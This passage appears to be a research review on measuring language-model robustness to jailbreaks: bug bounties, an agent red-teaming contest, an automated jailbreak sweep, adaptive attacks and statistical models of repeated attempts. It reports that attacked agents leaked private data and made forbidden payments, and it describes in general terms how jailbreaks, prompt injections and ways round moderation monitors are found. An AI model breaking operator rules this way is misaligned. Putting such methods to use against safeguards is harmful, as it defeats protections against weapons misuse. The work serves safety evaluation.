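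Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but concedes that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty program for AI flaws, claims that it already had 11 jailbreaks before the one that made headlines. 0DIN has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, but both claims can be true if all 11 jailbreaks were narrow.

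### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on questions about biological weapons. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within two months, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a continuing private program.

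| Start | Product | Challenge | Top prize | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | The same $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | Five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
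| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, with GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

The changes had opposite effects on the challenge's difficulty. From GPT-5 on, the written terms required a winning prompt to get its answers without setting off OpenAI's moderation, so an entrant could get past all of the model's refusals and still win nothing because a separate monitor flagged the attempt. Cutting the questions from ten to five made the challenge easier. If an attack had an independent 80% chance on each question, it would clear ten questions about 11% of the time and five about 33% of the time. The true effect is probably smaller, because an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

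OpenAI limited the GPT-5.5 bounty to Codex, its coding tool, so the results might not apply to the same model in ChatGPT, where the safeguards around it could be different.

OpenAI chose the entrants for each program. It invited biology red-teamers it trusted and considered applications from others. In 2025, applicants had to submit a short plan of attack. Entrants also had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in the first three programs covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

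OpenAI did not report in its announcements of these programs whether anyone had won, and the agreements prevent entrants from reporting it, so outsiders can't tell whether a prize is unclaimed or was paid without an announcement. OpenAI raised the GPT-5.5 reward from $25,000 to $50,000 with 18 days of testing left, which weakly suggests that nobody had claimed the original reward by then. But OpenAI might also have wanted to keep the terms the same for both models, or to pay for further jailbreaks after a first winner.

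Anthropic has published full results for its first bounty and the public demo, and interim results for the 2026 bounty. All three sets of results are more informative than a prize announcement because they include how much effort people made and how far they got.

Other testers did find weaknesses in the OpenAI products. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, around the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as the reports came in, and the institute retested them. Entrants to the bounties faced systems that skilled attackers had already helped repair, so even if nobody won, the original safeguards might have been easy to break.

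### What an unclaimed prize can show

The case for treating prizes as evidence comes from the economics of computer security. Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed measuring a system's strength by its cost to break, the least someone would have to spend to find a new way in. A developer can estimate this cost by offering a reward. If someone claims it, the cost was probably no more than the reward. If nobody does, the cost may be higher, and the developer can raise the offer until someone succeeds.

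A simple model shows what an unclaimed prize implies. Suppose a hunter values an hour of work at $w$ dollars, has a chance $\lambda$ of finding a winning jailbreak in each hour, and would receive a reward of $R$ dollars. Another hour is worth the effort only if

$$\lambda R > w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda} < \frac{R}{w}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ is the average number of hours the search would take. For a hunter who values an hour at $100, a $50,000 reward justifies an average search of up to 500 hours, and a $15,000 reward up to 150. If many such hunters knew about the $50,000 reward and none of them claimed it, a winning jailbreak would probably take them more than 500 hours to find.

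That conclusion holds only if skilled attackers know about the reward, are allowed to enter, and have no better use for their time or for any flaw they find. The big companies' bounties are well known, so the first condition is mostly met, but entry is often restricted. OpenAI admits only people it has approved, and Anthropic says that vetting entrants to the private Fable 5 contest reduced the number of attempts. Some excellent attackers presumably don't want to give their names to an AI company, and the criminals the safeguards are meant to stop won't apply.

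The third condition is doubtful too. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional findings in OpenAI's general bug bounty can now earn more than three times the $50,000 offered for a biology jailbreak. The skills differ, but someone who has both may prefer to look for ordinary security flaws. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also gain more by selling it to another bounty program, using it, or becoming well known by publishing it, which a nondisclosure agreement rules out.

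Secrecy also weakens the inference if only the first winner is paid, because entrants who don't know whether someone has already won have to discount the reward. A 50% chance that the $50,000 is already gone cuts the search time it justifies from 500 hours to 250. OpenAI could avoid this by telling entrants when someone wins, and may well do so privately.

People also don't search only for money. The first Anthropic bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour, which is little for skilled technical work, and the demo began two days before Anthropic announced any prize. Many entrants probably enjoyed the problem or wanted to learn, so the hours they recorded are better evidence about the defense than the size of the prize. The task in the private Fable 5 contest was so hard that Anthropic worried about losing participants and switched to hourly pay. Hourly pay ensures a certain amount of effort,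 but Schechter's measure no longer applies because people earn money whether or not they find anything.

Like time-to-jailbreak, the cost to break measures the whole system. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that the company can catch them before people use them at scale, and the classifiers alone could achieve that. To learn about the model itself, a developer could offer the same reward under the same rules for jailbreaking the bare model, then compare how long the bare model and the full system last.

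### A contest between agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results of a public contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or payment systems. They tried to get the agents to break their operators' rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page.

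Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. This rate understates the risk because attackers can try again. Zou and colleagues collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others, which suggests that the flaws come from something the models have in common.

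This design is better than a bounty for comparing systems, because the same crowd attacks all of them at once under the same rules. It also counts narrow successes, which mostly don't count toward a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It reveals less about how much effort a serious attack takes, since breaking one rule in one scenario is much easier than finding a method that works on everything.

In the contest, a model's capability was only weakly correlated with its robustness to attack, although a model that understands its situation better should be better at noticing manipulation. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With only about 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.65, so a moderate link is still possible. But the data make it unlikely that greater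 capability is enough to make a model robust, so a developer that wants a robust model probably has to work on robustness directly.

The contest is harder to interpret as evidence about a disposition to refuse harm, because the overall success rate doesn't separate attacks that tricked the agent from attacks that exposed a weak disposition. An agent that forwards private data because of a hidden instruction may have mistaken the instruction for one from its user, and it might still refuse firmly if someone openly asked it to steal the same data. Some of the 60,000 successes probably reflect a weak disposition, particularly where the agent could see that the action was harmful and took it anyway.

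## Automated attack sweeps and the price of a jailbreak

In a contest, people choose which attacks to try and when to give up, so the effort behind each result varies. In an automated sweep, the tester fixes the effort in advance by drawing up a list of attacks, then runs the list against every model and counts how many work. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues ran such a sweep on the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

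### How the sweep worked

The team used only static attacks, built from 67 components that were mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. It avoided copying published prompts word for word because companies tend to block those. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, which the team calls variants. It drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work.

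The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, where it again had to work on at least half. They then ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests, and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it worked on at least 75% of them.

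The first stage probably discarded few good attacks, because a variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of working on at least four out of eight.

The judge made a bigger difference. It consisted of three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, which scored whether each response complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. A response had to pass all three to count as a success. The team labeled 600 responses by hand and found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

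These misses made the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fall below the threshold. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly across attacks, because ten attacks on an older Grok model passed in biology. Still, finding no biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than finding no cyber jailbreaks, because the judge missed only 11% of successes in cyber.

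The judge probably didn't miss many successful jailbreaks of the best-defended models. The team read 200 responses from two earlier well-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
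| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per random find | $58 | $278 | No finds | No finds |
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row covers requests the team sent without any attack. Gemini looks as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol on those requests, but 46% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for Gemini in at least one domain. For Grok, the figure was 77%.

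Grok and Gemini also seem to recognize these requests as harmful. When the team asked each model to classify the 360 requests without answering them, Gemini labeled or blocked all of them as harmful, and Grok did so for 359. Their failures under attack are therefore hard to explain as an inability to recognize harm. That ability just doesn't reliably control how they respond to the same request in a different form. By the behavioral definition, their refusal is shallow, and its flaws aren't sparse.

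Most jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, but many of the expert's worked in three or more. An attack that defeats refusals about both explosives and hacking probably exploits something the two kinds of refusal have in common. But the expert seems to have found the same kind of weakness as the random search. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of the random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both worked best on nearly the same combinations.

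### Requests that never reached the model

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply to guarded systems. The team also recorded how often the companies' systems blocked a plain request before the model began to answer, which shows how much the guards contributed. The ranges below cover the two kinds of request.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
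| Biological | 81–83% | 97–100% | 100% | 81–100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81–94% |
| Chemical | 39% | 0–3% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 0% | 100% | 3–20% |
| Explosive | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6–11% |

A filter blocked every plain request before it reached Claude Fable 5, so the perfect result on those requests is not evidence about the model itself. Some requests disguised by attacks may have reached the model, but the sweep can't distinguish the model's refusals from attacks the filter blocked first.

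Biology is the only domain where all four companies blocked most plain requests in advance, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. The judge's high miss rate in biology may have contributed, but outside safeguards are a likely reason that Grok and Gemini resisted the search only in that domain.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on chemical, radiological and explosive requests are more informative about the model. OpenAI's systems let most of these requests through, but the sweep still found no universal jailbreak, so something later in the process stopped the attacks. It could have been the model's own refusals, which would be some evidence that its safety behavior goes deep, or monitors that read its reasoning and output as it writes.

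Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how one of them, Adam Gleave, became more optimistic about preventing catastrophic misuse after years of doubt. It credits one change in the models, which now reason before answering, and two kinds of monitoring, one of that reasoning and one of the models' internal states.

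### How to price a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, so the team also estimated what it would cost to find the first. It imagined an attacker who takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, discards any that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests, stopping at the first that proves reliable. The estimated cost is:

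$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[\,8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\,\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

The first factor, $\bar{c}$, is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the exchange and the company's rates. If a company halved its rates, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would halve too, even though its safeguards had not changed.

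The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets eight attempts, and the share $\bar{s}$ that passes the screen gets 95 more. Each variant that passes therefore gets 103 attempts, the sample size needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger.

The next factor is the number of variants the attacker expects to try. $|V|$ is the number of variants in the pool, and $w_v$ is the chance that variant $v$ would pass both the screen and the full test. The team discounts borderline variants before calculating this chance, so a variant with a measured success rate of exactly 75% counts for a little over a third as much as a reliable one.

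The last factor is the discount for near-duplicates. It compares $N_{\text{ind}}$, the effective number of successful variants if all were unrelated, with $N_{\text{eff}}$, the number after allowing for overlap. The ratio simplifies to:

$$\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u\, \rho_{uv}\, w_v}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

Here $\rho_{uv}$ is the number of components that variants $u$ and $v$ share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding components that every variant has. If $n$ successful variants have equal weight and every pair overlaps by $\rho$, the ratio is $1 + (n-1)\rho$.

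Suppose 20 variants in a pool of 1,000 are fully reliable, each attempt costs five cents, and 10% of variants pass the screen. On average, the attacker tries 50 variants and makes 17.5 attempts per variant, which costs about $44. If the 20 reliable variants have no components in common, $44 is the final estimate. If every pair of them overlaps by half, the last factor is 10.5 and the estimate rises to about $460.

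This factor helps in judging whether a model has many flaws or few. Twenty jailbreaks that are all versions of one idea may exploit a single flaw, which the developer could perhaps fix with one repair, while twenty unrelated jailbreaks suggest a broader weakness. But the formula compares only the attacks themselves, and attacks with nothing in common could exploit the same flaw in the model. A developer could check by repairing the system against one jailbreak and counting how many of the others stop working.

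The discount is questionable as a way to estimate cost. Someone who draws at random from a pool of 1,000 variants, 20 of which work, will find a working one after about 48 draws on average, no matter how similar the 20 are. The discount makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might lack the one idea that works.

The full formula gives estimates of $102 to $206 per jailbreak for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains where random search broke the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a simple average of $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok, which makes cyber its weakest domain, but under the full formula cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The order of the models is more stable than the order of the domains. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, when the team varied the formula's settings.

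These prices all apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A beginner would have to build or find one, while an expert might need far fewer attempts.

### None in a thousand

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team gives a price of more than $14,200 in every domain. This lower bound depends on how much the team searched. With no successes, the third factor would be infinite, so the team replaced the sum of the weights with 3, roughly the largest expected number of successes consistent with finding none. If the team had tested 10,000 variants and again found no successes, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

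The same reasoning limits how rare we can conclude the flaws are. If a share $p$ of the pool works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the pool would have passed the test. But in a pool of 100 million variants, 0.3% is 300,000.

| Share of the pool that works | Working variants among 100 million | Chance that 1,000 random draws find none |
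|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 300,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 99% |

The result is therefore strong evidence against flaws as common as Grok's 6.3%, but it hardly distinguishes a model with no working variants from one with 10,000. Finding none is nearly certain if the model's disposition is deep and still 90% likely if 10,000 variants in the pool work, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

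None of the expert's 500 variants worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If they are a fair sample of what that red-teamer would propose, at most about 0.6% of such proposals would work on these two models, compared with 77% on Grok. So attacks of this kind are probably at least 100 times less likely to succeed on these two models than on Grok.

The hacking results are a direct sign that flaws can remain even when an automated sweep finds nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round before launch and expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, but the sweep found none a few days after launch. The testers had privileged access and could adapt their attacks, and either advantage might explain the difference.

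Developers also run far larger searches than this one. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times the $14,200 bound. If a company searches on that scale and blocks the attacks it finds, a smaller search built from public components may well find nothing, whether or not the model's disposition has changed.

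On July 24, 2026, an independent jailbreaker announced an attack on models for which the sweep found no attacks, but withheld the method. That makes the announcement weak evidence, although the sweep could easily have missed such an attack.

### From one generation to the next

Timm and colleagues also ran the sweep on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall.

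This pattern fits a targeted defense of biology much better than a deeper disposition against harm. If Grok had become more inclined to refuse harmful requests in general, it should have resisted at least some of the chemistry, explosives or hacking attacks that had worked before. The high rate of blocked biology requests on Grok 4.5 suggests that a safeguard outside the model is the likely cause. But the team published blocking rates only for the four newest models, so SpaceXAI could also have trained the model itself on biology requests.

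Progress on Claude looks steadier in a count by 0DIN, which tested known jailbreaks on three successive models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended before testing was complete. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8. The results are compatible if most of 0DIN's 91 jailbreaks were narrow.

All three explanations predict a falling count of known attacks, so 0DIN's figures don't help to choose between them. Grok's uneven results are more useful because they show where the improvement stopped.

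### Attackers that adapt

The leaderboard study left out adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

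Three of the defenses trained the model itself on known attacks in the hope that it would learn to resist new ones. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the static attacks in a standard test of prompt injection but 96% of the adaptive ones. Against another, Circuit Breakers, adaptive attacks succeeded on every item in a public set of harmful requests. The models' learned resistance to the attacks in their training mostly didn't extend to new ones. This is close to the sparse-flaws explanation, because failures were rare among familiar attacks but easy for an attacker to find by searching. The match is imperfect because the 96% success rate may have required different attacks for different tasks, while a universal jailbreak needs only one method.

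Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four tested filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

These rates may not apply to the best commercial systems. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also tested most of the defenses one at a time, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI combine several and can ban attackers. The study is good evidence that a low success rate for static attacks can be badly misleading, but we can't use it to estimate how misleading the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are.

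A benchmark with more recent models shows a smaller gap. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had AI attackers try to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first attempt and 8–19% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Some of that increase could come from repetition alone. If a static attack had a 1% chance on each try, 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Isolating the effect of adapting would require giving the static attacker 15 tries as well.

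The same benchmark shows how an average can hide a specific weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. A disposition that held equally well in every scenario would not produce such an exception, although some scenarios may confuse one model more than another.

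### Training against an automated attacker

One response to adaptive attacks is to train the model against an attacker that adapts. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem longer, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for language models. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to carry out prompt injections. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and rewarded a varied group of defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

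In scenarios that differed from its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Less than a year earlier, people had done better than automated search in a study by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected set of cases, the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. The two comparisons used different people, targets and rules, but they suggest that automated attackers are catching up quickly. If so, it will become less reassuring that a model withstands static attacks.

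OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.05% of the time. OpenAI tested this in settings it had held back from training, so the model hadn't just memorized particular scenarios. But the test used the same attacker that had produced the training attacks, and OpenAI had already finished training it, so it had no chance to learn how to beat the new model. The result shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, which is a weaker achievement than resisting attackers in general.

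Other results better indicate how far the gains extend. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI knew about this class and could have trained against it. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary abilities held steady and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests by default, so the improvement probably doesn't come from excessive caution.

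These results don't settle whether the robustness would hold against an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI could test this by training a new attacker from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6, with different starting points and rewards, and measuring how much computing it needs to succeed. If the new attacker quickly found a method that worked nearly everywhere, that would mean GPT-Red had mostly made the flaws sparser. If it needed much more computing and then succeeded only in scattered cases, that would be evidence of a deeper change.

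Even a good result on that test would apply mainly to prompt injection. A model could become very good at ignoring planted instructions without getting much better at refusing a user who openly asks for help with a weapon.

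## Statistical models of repeated attacks and undiscovered flaws

An attacker whose attempt fails can simply try again. A model's replies vary, so a request that it has refused a thousand times may still get an answer later. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A test set contains many requests with different values of $p$, so the success rate after $N$ attempts is the average of this expression over all of them. Two systems with the same success rate on a single attempt can therefore have very different success rates after a thousand attempts.

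### Same average, different weaknesses

Two hypothetical systems both fail on about 0.1% of single attempts. In the uniform system, every request has a failure probability of $p = 0.001$ per attempt. In the uneven system, 1% of requests have $p = 0.1$ and the rest have $p = 10^{-6}$.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, uniform system | Requests broken, uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
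| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 10% |

An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past every refusal on the uniform system. On the uneven system, a few requests succeed almost at once, but each of the others takes about a million attempts on average.

The uneven system fails on fewer requests, but its curve doesn't show why the model refuses the rest. The model might have a deep disposition to refuse, with a few odd gaps, or the developer might have trained it heavily on 99% of the test requests and never worked on the remaining 1%. To tell which, a tester would have to look at what the requests that succeed have in common, and then try requests from outside the test set.

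Results for a single request can be ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose an attacker sends a new random variant of the request each time, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. This could mean that one variant in a thousand works every time (a sparse flaw) or that every variant works one time in a thousand. The success curve is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester can resend a variant that worked once. It will work every time if the flaw is sparse, and almost never if every variant has the same small chance of working.

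In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) retried variants that had succeeded once and found that they worked again about 20% of the time, so most were neither reliable nor purely lucky. That average covers both easy requests, where many variants may work fairly often, and hard ones, where a success is more likely to depend on a rare variant.

### The power law and where it comes from

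Hughes and colleagues attacked each of 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 random variants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when they asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 variants and 78% within 10,000. For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

Once most requests have broken, the left side is close to the share that have not. The law then implies that this share shrinks by the same factor each time attempts increase tenfold. If $b$ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the share.

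Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. For text requests, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were too low for the models that were easiest to break. The models they tested are now old, and an attacker today could rarely send 10,000 variants of a forbidden request to a commercial system without losing the account. But the law affected how researchers thought about repeated attacks, because it seemed to let them predict the result of a large attack from a small one.

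The law is puzzling at first, because the chance that a single request survives $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from the earlier study and found that individual requests do follow the exponential. The power law appears only in the average, because a few very stubborn requests survive long after the rest have broken. If the density of requests near $p = 0$ has the form $C p^{\,b-1}$, the share that survives is

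$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, C p^{\,b-1} \, dp \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\, N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant for any given $b$. A smaller $b$ means that more requests are nearly unbreakable. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of stubborn requests. All its requests broke within the budget, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

The exponent therefore describes the firmest refusals. The single-attempt rate depends mostly on the weakest ones. In the uneven system above, 1% of the requests account for 99.9% of single-attempt successes, so a developer could cut the single-attempt rate about a thousandfold by strengthening the refusals to those requests alone.

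A small test can underestimate how likely a request is to succeed over many more attempts. If each attempt has a success probability of $p = 0.005$, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail. A tester who uses the simple method of treating the observed success rate as the true one will then predict that the request never succeeds, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by fitting a Beta distribution to the success chances of all the requests together. Its predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the simple method.

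Feng and colleagues also found that the best attack on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts. One attack succeeded more often on a single attempt, but a second attack had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the second attack had broken 93% of the requests and the first 75%. The order of two models could reverse in the same way, so a ranking at one number of attempts may not hold at another.

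### The barrier model

A Beta distribution implies a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't fixed and proposes a different model, borrowed from the physics of glassy materials. A harmful reply requires crossing a barrier, and the chance that one reply to variant $a$ of request $r$ is harmful is

$$p_{r,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_r - \eta_{r,a}/T}\right)$$

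Here $\alpha_r$ is the part of the barrier common to every variant of the request. The extra height $\eta_{r,a}$ depends on the variant and follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta_r$ and mean $1/\beta_r$. The temperature $T$ controls how random the model's replies are. If $\alpha_r = 2$, $\eta_{r,a} = 3$ and $T = 1$, a reply is harmful with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. A variant with no extra height would succeed 14% of the time, the highest rate possible for any variant of that request.

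Across requests, $\alpha_r$ and $\log \beta_r$ follow a joint normal distribution. Five numbers describe the whole model: two averages, two spreads and a correlation. If an attacker tries $N$ variants and samples $M$ replies to each, the predicted success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(N, M) = \Big\langle\, 1 - \big[\big\langle (1 - p_{r,a})^M \big\rangle_a\big]^N \Big\rangle_r$$

where the inner brackets average over variants and the outer ones over requests. Separating variants from replies helps to distinguish sparse flaws from luck. If a few variants work reliably, $\alpha_r$ is low and the extra heights are large. If every variant has the same faint chance, $\alpha_r$ is high and the extra heights are small.

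Biroli tested the statistical model on five open-weight language models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Two Qwen models each received 400 harmful requests, with 100 variants of each request and 300 replies to each variant. The other three received 100 requests each and fewer variants. The statistical model's five numbers reproduced measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a fit with 800 separate numbers.

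A harder test used data on only 100 variants per request to predict a separate run of 10,000. On the two Qwen models, Biroli's predictions of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. The measured exponent rose with the number of attempts, from 0.33 at 30 to 0.89 at 3,000 on the larger Qwen model. If exponents generally rise like this, a power law fitted to a small test will overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after a large attack. That would also explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for the weakest models.

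After many attempts, the curve depends on the test set as well as the model. Once an attacker has broken all but the hardest request, the average depends almost entirely on that request and falls exponentially. Other researchers had reported a sudden exponential turn as a property of the models, but Biroli found that the turn came after more attempts when the test set contained more requests. A tester who wants to know how well the firmest refusals hold up therefore needs more requests, because more attempts on the same few won't help.

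The fitted averages can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Biroli tuned the strength of the attack separately for each one. The attack added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the request. Biroli set the noise level so that the attack would succeed on 1–5% of attempts for the median request, which makes the models look similar on average. When Biroli varied the noise on the smaller Qwen model, the typical success rate implied by the fit ranged from 0.1% to about 4%.

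One comparison, of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after chatbot training, does use the same noise level. The fit implies a typical success rate of 49% before the training and 1.2% after. The training clearly made the model more resistant, but only to this kind of random noise.

The fits also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B resist attacks in different ways. For a typical request to Llama, most variants are much less likely to work than the best possible one, which would work 63% of the time. For Gemma, the variants differ little, and even the best would work only 7% of the time. Llama's failures therefore look more like sparse flaws, and Gemma's more like a small chance of failure on every variant.

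This contrast is tentative because the numbers depend on the judge as well as the noise. Biroli's main automated judge flagged 4.4% of the smaller Qwen model's replies as harmful, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same replies. A manual check found that only 14% of the replies the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Switching to the stricter judge cut the best possible variant's success rate on a typical request from 16% to 0.9%. The form of the statistical model depended less on the judge, and its forecasts were accurate with either one.

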